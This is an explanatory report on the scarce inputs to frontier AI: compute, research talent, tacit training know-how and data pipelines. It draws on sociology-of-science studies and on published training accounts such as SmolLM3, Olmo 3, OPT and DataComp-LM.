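# Research talent, data pipelines and organizational know-how as scarce inputs to frontier AI

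## What goes into a frontier model, and when is an input scarce?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 held the top two places on the capability index in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer applies to text or an image to produce an answer. To produce good weights, a company needs chips, data, methods, skilled people and an organization in which those people can work together. Chips get most of the attention and much of the money, but people in the field disagree about whether they are also the main limit on progress.

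### The inputs

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, measured in operations or hours of chip time. Training starts from random weights. The chips use the weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, compare the prediction with the actual token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The predictions become good over trillions of tokens. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a standard rule that training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

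That figure covers the final training run, which produces the weights of a released model. Companies also need compute to run finished models for customers, and a great deal more for research: trial runs at smaller scales, artificial training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final training runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at about 23 and 12 per cent. By these estimates, all three companies spent most of the money on finding out what to do. The error bars are wide, and the figures measure dollars rather than operations (chips sit idle more often during experiments), but the companies differ so much in size and business that the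 pattern is probably not a quirk of one of them.

Training a frontier model takes different data at different stages. The first stage needs text in bulk, from web pages, books and computer code. Later stages need worked answers from experts and reinforcement-learning environments, which are harder to obtain. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and an automatic or human grader rewards success. A company's data pipeline consists of the people, software and suppliers that collect, filter, generate and grade all this data.

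Algorithms are the methods for building and training a model, including the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the order of the training stages. A better algorithm gets the same result with less compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances common to the whole field cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between 2023 and the winter of 2024–25. Unlike a chip, an algorithm can be used by any number of companies at the same time once it is public.

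People choose which ideas to test, interpret the results, and keep thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. Their employer adds organizational know-how, which is what a team can do through its routines, tools and division of labour beyond what any one member knows. For example, a data specialist who notices that a batch of text is damaged helps only if a colleague can trace the damage and someone else has the authority to stop the run.

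### Why a model copies and the ability to make the next one does not

A model's weights are stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, the 100-billion-weight model above takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips to run it can use the complete model the same day. They can also train it further, or use its outputs to train another model, a technique called distillation.

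The weights file contains the result of a team's research but very little about how the team reached it. Nobody can tell from the file which data the team discarded, which promising ideas failed at large scale, or what the engineers did when a training run began to go wrong. A thief who also took the code and the laboratory notes would know much more, but would still need chips for a larger run, new data, and people able to judge what to try next. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has all of these, yet its revised share prospectus warns investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

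Denain and Wu point out that if most research compute goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, without repeating the whole search. The size of that fraction depends on how much of the leader's knowledge the competitor can acquire without hiring the leader's staff.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Sociologists of science distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who used them to argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that someone can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and hand over by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. People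 acquire it by practice or from others who have it. Training code is explicit knowledge, while a sense that a run "looks wrong" two days before the error curve turns upward would be tacit, at least until someone identifies the sign and writes it down.

The classic study is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), an account of laboratories building a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Others had managed about half that pressure at best. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed members of the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited his study because it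 was easy to tell whether one worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished papers and internal reports, though several had tried. Another British group built what its members thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate, and gave up. Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or through people who went to work there. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced involved someone moving long-term. Intermediaries were no use unless they had built a laser themselves. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never made a laser work.

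Even after a visit, many attempts failed, and the learners went back or telephoned again. Part of the reason was rivalry, as scientists answered questions but volunteered nothing. The source laboratories also did not fully understand their own machines. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 over it. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

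Collins chose a new, hands-on field in which tacit knowledge would be easy to see, and he accepted that a laboratory working only from papers might still build the laser by reinventing it. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced design. The study is therefore good evidence that documents can fail to convey a skill, but much weaker evidence that a lack of contact holds back a capable rival for long.

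In later work on a different experiment, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, broke the idea into five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact:

- tricks that the expert hides, or that a journal has no room to print;
- details that the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not know to ask about;
- things that one has to see or feel, because words and pictures do not convey them;
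- habits that matter although neither party has noticed them;
- abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people have without knowing how they do it.

The differences matter for AI because some of these kinds of knowledge would stay scarce longer than others. A hidden trick is secret rather than deeply tacit, and one conversation can end its scarcity. An unnoticed habit may go unshared through many conversations, then stop being a barrier once somebody understands the underlying science. Collins adds that people eventually build a difficult procedure into equipment or methods that anyone can use, so the skill is no longer scarce.

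His case there was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after a disturbance. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about twenty years before anyone in the West could match them. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed. It succeeded in June 1999 after another visit and another week of long days in the laboratory. The skill had been slow to spread until then, but it moved fairly easily the next time, when a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

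### Three meanings of "scarce"

In arguments about AI, "scarce" can mean at least three things. An input may be expensive. It may be slow to build, so that spending more does not soon produce more of it. Or it may be what economists call the binding constraint, meaning that a little more of it would speed progress more than a little more of any other input.

Compute is expensive and fairly slow to build. It is Anthropic's largest cost, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has nevertheless been growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. Experience also takes time to build. If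 a large training run takes months, seeing several through takes years. A company in a hurry can hire someone with that experience from a competitor, but this doesn't increase the industry's supply of experienced people.

An input can be expensive or slow to obtain without being the binding constraint. Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million a year on chips and $10 million on 20 researchers. Each experiment uses $100,000 of chip time, so the chips allow 900 experiments a year. Each researcher can plan and interpret 30 a year, so the staff can handle 600. If progress is the number of experiments that someone finishes and understands, the number of researchers limits it, even though chips take up most of the budget.

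| Change | Experiments the chips allow | Experiments the staff can handle | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| $5 million more for chips | 950 | 600 | 600 |
| $5 million for 10 more researchers instead | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| A further $5 million for 10 more researchers | 900 | 1,200 | 900 |

Suppose a company spends 90 per cent of its budget on chips but has too few people to make use of more. Spending another $5 million on chips would achieve nothing, because people are the binding constraint. After ten hires, chips become the constraint, and further hiring is wasted until more chips arrive. The binding constraint can therefore differ between companies and change from one year to the next.

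If managers could spend freely and get what they paid for quickly, they would shift money between chips and salaries until the last dollar did as much good in one place as in the other. A constraint that persists is therefore usually one that money cannot fix quickly, because the chips have not arrived or there are too few of the right people. Anthropic describes itself in its prospectus as "compute-constrained", Tom's Hardware reports, in the sense that customers want more than its chips can serve. Since the company runs one pool of compute for all purposes, the shortage presumably limits research too. But the description is mainly about sales, and it leaves open whether another chip or another researcher would do more for the next model.

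### Complements and substitutes

In the toy laboratory, every experiment needs a fixed amount of chip time and a fixed amount of attention. Inputs needed together like this are complements. With strict complements, the input that runs out first limits the number of experiments, and any surplus of the other is wasted.

Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. A good researcher may infer from a small run what a large one would have shown, which saves chips. A laboratory with chips to spare may try a hundred settings where a laboratory with fewer would have to reason its way to the right setting. If chips and researchers replace each other easily, a company short of one can make up for it by buying more of the other. Real cases mostly lie between perfect substitution and none at all, and economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution.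 This may also differ by task. Extra chips can replace thought in choosing a setting, but they help little in deciding what a model should be trained on.

### Compute or people

The first of the two main positions is that compute decides who is at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues support it with a statistical analysis of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among training compute, progress common to the field, the developer, and a remainder specific to each model. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar view, arguing that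 better ideas, imitation and distillation all help a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute but probably do not close the gap.

On the other view, any rich company can order chips, but it can't order the ability to use them well. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to argue that talent is likely a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. That was in 2023, and most AI researchers do not build frontier models, so the finding is weak evidence about the few companies that do. Data from Mertens and colleagues support the view better. Among smaller models, some developers got as much from a unit of compute as others got from 61 units. Even within one company, models near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. Some of this variation is surely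 due to skill, but the share attributed to developers also includes the effects of good datasets and of distillation from stronger models, which partly draws on someone else's compute.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company that trains with thousands of times more compute than before has had to learn how to do it, and a regression attributes the whole gain to compute. The study also counts only the training of released models and leaves out the much larger sum that companies spend on research. Compute and talent also tend to go together. Epoch AI thinks that the companies with the most compute probably have the best researchers, because they pay more. It is quite possible that both camps are partly right, and that compute determines which companies can compete at the frontier while know-how determines how they rank.

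Cases in which one input changes while the other stays roughly constant can help separate the two positions. A company with plenty of chips but few people who have trained a frontier model should reach the frontier soon after the chips are running if compute determines who leads. If know-how does, the company should lag until it hires such people and then improve quickly. If a strong team loses access to new chips, it should fall steadily behind on the first view but keep up for years on the second. When a few researchers join a rival and it closes the gap within months on the chips it already had, they must have brought something that its papers and its own staff lacked. AI systems that do research work offer another test, since they make skilled labour more plentiful without themselves adding any chips.

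Such cases seldom isolate one input, because researchers choose employers partly for their chips, and investors pay for chips partly because of who the researchers are. The most useful cases involve a sudden change from outside, such as a government banning chip exports to a country whose researchers stay where they are.

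## What do experienced training teams know that papers leave out?

A paper about a new model usually presents the recipe that worked. Readers learn little about the experiments that failed, the fault that delayed work by a week, or the disagreement over whose improvement went into the final run. Lewis Tunstall trains models at Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models. In the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, he says that most of the decisions that matter never reach the published paper. A few teams have since published much of the missing material in logbooks, playbooks and essays. Most of these teams work some way from the frontier, but their records let readers follow a project from the first experiments to release.

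### Choosing the experiments

Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so a project starts with ablations, which are short training runs that change one thing and keep everything else fixed. The most detailed public account is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It covers SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights that the company trained on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month. The team ran more than 100 ablations for it. A typical one trained a model with 1 billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which took eight chips a day and a half.

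A training setup has dozens of interacting parts that could be changed, so a team must first judge which changes are worth testing. Reasoning is of limited help. Training on scientific papers doesn't produce stronger models in practice and can make small ones worse, even though the papers seem like excellent training text. Published advice can fail too. Earlier research had recommended a mixture with 25 per cent computer code, because code seemed to improve other abilities. When the SmolLM3 team tried this, scores on English tests fell significantly, and the team settled on 10 per cent.

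SmolLM3's ablations and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours and its final training run took 276,480, or about 63 per cent of the total. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run's share at OpenAI in 2024 was about a tenth. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI's covers the research of a whole company. SmolLM3 also started from a known design and from Hugging Face's own recipe for a smaller model, so the team and others had already done much of the exploration. In Denain and Wu's study, MiniMax's larger share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's does not.

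Nathan Lambert led post-training for the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he offers the rule of thumb that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

### From small runs to the final run

A small experiment is useful only if its result holds at full size. In Hugging Face's experience, a team can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps may stop helping later, so it needs a longer test. Some questions need the full-size model from the start. For example, a small model may struggle with many languages that a larger one absorbs easily, and a team that tested on it would then choose the wrong data mixture. Full-size tests are too expensive for very large models. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a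 trillion weights, and its developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion.

Extrapolating from small models to large ones seems to be easier in post-training, the stages in which a model that can already predict text learns to follow instructions and reason. Lambert reports that in Tülu 3, a post-training project that Ai2 finished in November 2024, about 80 per cent of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights, 19 per cent used one with 70 billion, and a handful used one with 405 billion. The results transferred well to the larger models, though the team still evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) in four months.

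When Hugging Face plans a final training run, it starts from a design that works and makes only changes that tests have shown to help. But a team can only test the differences it has noticed. SmolLM3 had passed all its tests when the full run began, and four things then went wrong.

Within hours, the number of tokens processed per second collapsed. The full 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled a shared storage system, which kept removing files that the run still needed. The team copied the data onto every machine, but the speed still dropped at intervals because the program that feeds text to the chips built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The ablations had been too short to trigger this problem. The team switched to the program it had used for its previous model, SmolLM2. The error curve then looked noisier, which reminded the team of a shuffling bug it had tracked down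 a few years earlier. The replacement program was reading each document in order, so one long, bad file of code could fill a whole batch.

After these repairs the run went smoothly for two days. But at about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, although it was nearly twice the size and had better data. Its training error was falling normally. SmolLM3 was too large to train on one chip, so the software split it across two, and a bug had given both halves the same random starting numbers. The team fixed the bug and started again from zero, because it reckoned that continuing would have meant paying almost twice as much for a model about as good as the old one.

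The team found this last bug within a day of noticing the gap, because it had tested nearly everything else and still had SmolLM2's checkpoints to compare against. A newcomer with the same chips and recipe would have seen a model that trained smoothly and kept improving.

### Keeping thousands of chips at work

In a large run the chips work in lockstep, so one failure can stop all of them. The team then restarts from the last checkpoint and loses whatever the chips have done since. If a failure comes every three hours, a team that saves a checkpoint once an hour loses half an hour of work each time on average, or about a sixth of the run. Saving every ten minutes cuts the loss to about 3 per cent, although each save also takes time. Teams also keep spare machines ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that a 65-billion-weight model was trained on 60 machines with four more in reserve, and that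 the run had hardware trouble almost every week.

A large training job can fail about every three hours. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and about 78 per cent of the failures were hardware faults, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures showing that a job on 1,024 chips runs for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job. At the smaller job's failure rate per chip, the larger job would have failed about every half hour. Newer chips and different ways of counting failures may explain part of that gap, and better upkeep presumably explains some of the rest.

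In 2022 much of this work was manual. That year Meta released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months on 992 chips, during which the team took more than 100 machines out of service. Meta also published the team's logbook. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post, describes it as a 114-page record of months of round-the-clock work by nine people. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the project, calculates from the logbook that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

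Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16 times as many chips as OPT used and kept them doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports both figures. The measures differ somewhat from the OPT one, but software now does much of what the OPT team did by hand.

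A laboratory can also learn quickly from its own mistakes. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes one that lost a lot of progress to restarts during a large run. A month later, when it trained a model with 123 billion weights, it saved more often and had added a way to stop a job without losing the latest work, and the run was steadier. By August 2026, such lessons were being taught at a summer school, where Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, spent about 90 minutes on how to start a run and keep it running, including automatic restarts.

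### When the training error jumps

The training error sometimes shoots up even when the chips are fine. It may come down again by itself, or the model may never recover. Zhang and colleagues, who trained OPT, found that they could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, so that each step adjusted the weights less. Choosing the checkpoint took judgement. When the error jumped, a scaling factor used in the chips' arithmetic also crashed to zero, and the signals in the last layer of the network grew sharply. The team therefore restarted from points where the scaling factor was still healthy and the signals would shrink afterwards. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but training soon stalled, and resetting the scaling factor helped only in some cases.

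In this case, tacit knowledge was becoming explicit, and ByteDance has since automated part of the job with a system that looks for fivefold jumps in the error or in the size of the corrections to the weights. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that a fault may already have damaged the training by the time either number jumps. Hugging Face admits that it doesn't fully understand these instabilities, though it knows they become more frequent in larger runs, so a warning sign that works at one size may not work at the next.

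### Judging whether the model is better

All these decisions depend on measurements, which are easy to misread. Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on it shows a lower error without being more capable. Small models often do no better than chance on difficult tests, and a difference between two models' scores may be noise. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains how Ai2 dealt with this for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The team combined scores from tests of similar abilities and developed substitute measures that register progress in small models. It also lengthened noisy tests or dropped them.

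A strict quality score can also mislead a team about its data. For Llama 3, Meta had earlier versions of the model grade programming examples and kept only those with perfect marks. Results got worse because the filter removed too many of the hard problems, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest ones until they passed. At Hugging Face, people discovered by chatting with a half-finished model that a bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from the training data.

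Even comparing two models takes skill. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 on one reading test using their own setup, they could not reproduce its published result, and they suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. This is why Hugging Face tells teams to reproduce the published scores of rival models before training anything. Yet some of the tests for its own model, SmolLM3, were not ready when training began, and one arrived only a few days before release.

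### Combining the work of many teams

A company can run experiments in parallel, but it has to combine the results in one model. Ai2 let small groups quickly test individual data sources, then tested candidate mixtures centrally. For one late stage of training, it ran two versions side by side on 512 chips each and merged them. Meta averaged the weights of models from different experiments, and went through six rounds of collecting data and retraining Llama 3. Averaging may avoid some arguments about which version to keep, but someone still has to choose the data and design for the next run.

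Lambert thinks this is where large laboratories fail. They can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but he sees no way to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions on data and design. An organization can therefore do a lot of good research and never combine it. Directors make the problem worse if they delay a release until it includes their own group's work, or order a technical change that the experiments don't support. He recommends a small core team, in one room if possible, with a fixed schedule and a tolerance for failed runs. Some of his evidence comes from off-the-record conversations with people who run frontier laboratories, which outsiders can't check, but he has also managed such work himself.

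Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, given enough compute. That is plausible for the run itself, but they would start from software, datasets and designs that many others had spent years improving.

### What people carry and what they leave behind

Researchers call the skill of picking promising experiments "taste". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yi Tay both stress it, according to *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, the notes to an interview with Tay. Tay trained large models at Google before co-founding the start-up Reka. His account of the move, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024), is useful because he still had his skills but no longer had Google's tools.

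Tay explains that the systematic way to build a large model is to test ideas at 1 billion weights, keep the ones that work, and repeat at 8, 64 and 300 billion. Reka did not have the compute for this, so it relied on what researchers call "yolo runs", which change many things at once on instinct. Tay says Reka needed only a few small runs to get good models with 7 and 21 billion weights, and that it matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year. He gives much of the credit to intuition he and his colleagues built up in earlier jobs. If he is right, their intuition replaced a good deal of research compute. But one success is limited evidence, because a start-up whose intuition had failed would have had less reason to publish an essay about it.

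At Reka, Tay missed the organization he had around him at Google. A model with 20 billion weights once trained there for a month without failing, because someone had accidentally left it running. Reka rented its chips from several providers. Some of the clusters broke down every few hours, and some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints. Tay also missed Google's code, its storage system and the dedicated team that looked after the hardware. Reka spent months building replacements, including its own file system. At that size, then, a capable team could rebuild this organizational support within a year, but it would lose time that it would rather have spent on models.

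What one person knows can become the organization's knowledge if someone records it. SmolLM2's checkpoints belonged to Hugging Face and would have stayed there whoever resigned, but knowledge of the old shuffling bug might have been lost unless someone had written it down. A team that stays together also saves time. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 would have taken about a month less if the same people had worked on such projects all year. He accepts that the best employees will always hold a lot of know-how that others lack, and advises laboratories to limit this as far as they can. Laboratories risk losing this know-how now because leading researchers keep moving between companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August 2026 that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the employees who stay.

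Lambert still names compute as the biggest bottleneck in projects like Tülu 3, followed by people willing to grind through one data experiment after another. Tülu 3 ran on 100 to 600 chips at a time, so his ranking may not hold for a company with hundreds of thousands.

### How much of the know-how is now public

Some developers have released nearly everything, including their recipes, code and mistakes, which raises the question of how the remaining know-how can be scarce.

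| Model | Weights | Chips used | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 175 billion | 992 | Code and logbook, with weights for researchers on request |
| LLM360 K2 (2025) | 65 billion | 480 | A fully open model and an account of its hardware faults |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 384 | Data mixtures, settings and an account of what went wrong |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Up to 1,024 | Data, code, checkpoints and training logs |

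These releases let an outside team with about a thousand chips reproduce models of up to a few tens of billions of weights. The team can start from the same data as Ai2, run the same code and compare its progress with Ai2's checkpoints. The result would be respectable for its size, since Olmo 3's largest model comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on tests of reasoning, after training on about a sixth as many tokens.

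Much of a training recipe is software, which copies exactly, so the knowledge in it stops being tacit very quickly. Collins's laser builders, by contrast, could copy a description of a machine but still had to make the parts. Hugging Face fixed the bug in SmolLM3's starting numbers with a few lines of code, and anyone who uses the corrected program benefits without knowing there was ever a problem.

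The published recipes are for much smaller projects than those at the frontier. Ai2's 32-billion-weight model took about 1.4 million chip-hours, and SmolLM3's main run took under 0.3 million. As early as 2024, Meta used about 21 million hours on the same type of chip in 54 days of training Llama 3. The OPT logbook describes a model with more weights than any of the open ones from 2025, but it is four years old. Problems that appear only in long runs or on very large clusters are therefore the least likely to have been published. Lambert adds that Tülu 3 aimed to improve about ten test scores, while frontier laboratories track hundreds, and good practice for managing so many is far from settled.

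Open releases also contain much more about what to do than about how to decide what to do next. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that producing the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million and took 56 days, but these figures cover only applying the best recipe and exclude the research that found it. Frontier companies keep their records of such research private.

There is also little evidence on how well a newcomer would do with the documents alone. The teams that wrote them were already experienced. Hugging Face had trained several families of models before SmolLM3, and its team still warns that every run brings new surprises. They say that people learn training by doing it, and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. A good playbook probably shortens this learning considerably, but a new team would still need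 enough chips to practise on.

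## What is a data pipeline, and can a rival buy or copy one?

Frontier companies publish little about their training data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that even developers who give their models away, such as Meta, describe the data only in general terms. The fullest view of a pipeline therefore comes from Ai2, which released the text used to train Olmo 3 and the code used to prepare it. Richer companies follow much the same steps with more sources, then add paid experts, custom practice tasks and records of how people use their products.

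### From web pages to clean text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from it. Simple rules filtered out spam, adult sites, very short pages and anything not in English, which left 38.7 billion. Two-thirds of these were extra copies. The team removed them, then removed near-copies, such as one article under two different headers, and passages that recurred across many pages. This left 9.7 billion documents. After further selection, about one in 80 of the original pages contributed to the final mix.

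Software also has to extract the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies text that has already been extracted, which several well-known open datasets used. Li and colleagues tried two stricter extraction programs and trained a small model on each version of the text. The model trained on Common Crawl's version scored 20.7, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while those trained on the stricter versions scored 24.1 and 24.5. A team that knows about this difference can avoid losing several points by downloading the better program for free.

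Ai2 also collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and wrote software to turn them into plain text. About 100 million remained after cleaning and supplied 14 per cent of the mix. The crawler skipped sites that disallowed it and did not go behind paywalls. A company with more money can license private archives or scan books, as Anthropic has done, according to willdepue's essay *A Stargate for Data*, which argues for a huge increase in data collection.

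Older companies may have an advantage because they copied text years ago that a newcomer may no longer be able to collect. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, describe stricter privacy laws, platforms closing off access, and copyright holders pushing back.

### What a better filter is worth

After cleaning, a team still has more text than it wants and must choose the text that will produce the best model. DataComp-LM compares these choices while holding model design and compute constant, whereas released models differ in both as well as in data. Participants select documents from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model of fixed design with fixed code, and run it on 53 tests. The main score is its average on 22 of them. Li and colleagues ran 416 such experiments.

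In the comparison below, every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 138 billion tokens. Each run took 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,700 hours on an H100 chip. C4, Dolma, RedPajama and RefinedWeb are public datasets that other groups built.

| Training text | Main score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Filtered text, with Wikipedia, books and selected web pages as examples of quality | 37.5 |
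| Filtered text, with chat answers and simple explanations as examples of quality | 41.0 |

The filter was a small program that learned from examples to tell good text from ordinary web text. It rated every page, and the team kept the top tenth. When the examples of good text came only from Wikipedia, the trained model scored 35.7, lower than with RefinedWeb and no filter. The best examples were answers written for chat assistants, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five. Few people would have guessed this, and the team found that human judgements of quality were of limited use. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to the filtered text also lowered the score in tests on a smaller model, although the same additions improved poorer datasets.

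Better data therefore raised the score by 6.8 points with no extra training compute. Doubling the amount of text for a model trained on the best dataset, which also doubled the compute, raised the score by 4.8 points. By this rough comparison, switching from the worst dataset to the best helped more than doubling the compute.

The team then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 66.2 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. At six operations per weight per token, the run took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations and Meta's about 7.2 × 10²³. This comparison is much less controlled than the one in the table, because the team added code and mathematics to the data and merged two versions of the model, while Meta had trained its model well past the point where extra text brings large gains. The DataComp-LM model was also weaker than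 Meta's at code and mathematics, and the team tested no model with more than 7 billion weights.

The search needed little compute. Rankings of the datasets from models with 1.4 billion weights almost matched those from models with 6.9 billion, with a correlation of 0.96. Each of the smaller runs takes 240 chip-hours, which costs less than $500 at the $2 an hour that Ai2 uses in its accounts, so a university group could afford many of them. Ettinger and colleagues adopted the same extraction program, similar cleaning rules and the same kinds of examples for their filter in Olmo 3, published eighteen months later. A company that had discovered these methods privately would probably not have kept its advantage for long.

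### Setting the mixture

A team must also choose the share of each kind of text. General advice is unreliable, as Hugging Face found when the recommended share of computer code hurt SmolLM3. To find a good mix, Ai2 trained many models with only 30 million weights each, about five for every kind of text, and gave each model a different mix. It used the results to fit formulas that predict test scores from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted scores. A limit on repetition stopped the search from relying too heavily on small sources.

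The best mix contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does, and favoured Python over Java. Larger test models did worse with the new mix of web topics on only 13 of 54 tests. Ai2 also repeated the best pages within each topic up to seven times and dropped the worst, which worked better than a simple cut-off when good text was scarce.

The same method makes it easier to combine the work of several groups. Ai2 finished preparing its PDFs much later than its web text. To avoid repeating the whole search, it kept the proportions of its existing mix fixed, treated that mix as a single ingredient, and searched for the best way to combine it with the new material. A rival can copy the method from Ettinger and colleagues, but the proportions transfer less well because they depend on a developer's sources and on whether it cares most about mathematics, code or general knowledge.

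### Writing new data, and copying someone else's

Near the end of its initial training, Olmo 3 receives 100 billion tokens of richer material. More than half of this is synthetic, which generally means that another model wrote it. In one case, the Olmo team generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of 7,500 mathematics problems. To test a dataset, the team typically continued training an unfinished model on 5 billion tokens of that dataset and 5 billion of ordinary web text. For mathematics alone, it considered 25 sources and kept five after running 80 tests. Even free datasets need this testing. In Nvidia's Nemotron collection, four of five kinds of synthetic text worked less well than natural text.

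Ai2 also in effect tested whether datasets can be copied. It could not accept the licences on some of the best public datasets, which had been generated with Meta's Llama models, so it made its own versions from the published recipes, using Alibaba's Qwen 3 model for the mathematics. One copy raised the score on competition problems by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, and another raised it by 8.0 points, compared with 7.0. A copy of a programming dataset at first produced a gain of 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, but the gain rose to 13.5 when the team used more of the copy. The tests used different amounts of data, so small differences mean little, but a team with the recipe could evidently reproduce most of the original datasets' benefit.

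Trask and Strahm object that synthetic data is only a compressed form of the data behind it. If they are right, a copier that uses synthetic data depends on whoever trained the model that generated it, just as a company that trains on a rival's outputs depends on that rival. This matters less to a developer that is catching up than to one at the frontier, which has no stronger model to use.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reported significant gains from using a special data mix late in training. Its successor, Olmo 3, has almost the same model design but scores higher on some tests. Between the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 of March 2025 and the Olmo 3 of the same size that November, the average score rose from 20.5 to 39.7 on programming and from 53.9 to 61.9 on mathematics, while science knowledge barely changed. Better data probably accounts for most of the improvement.

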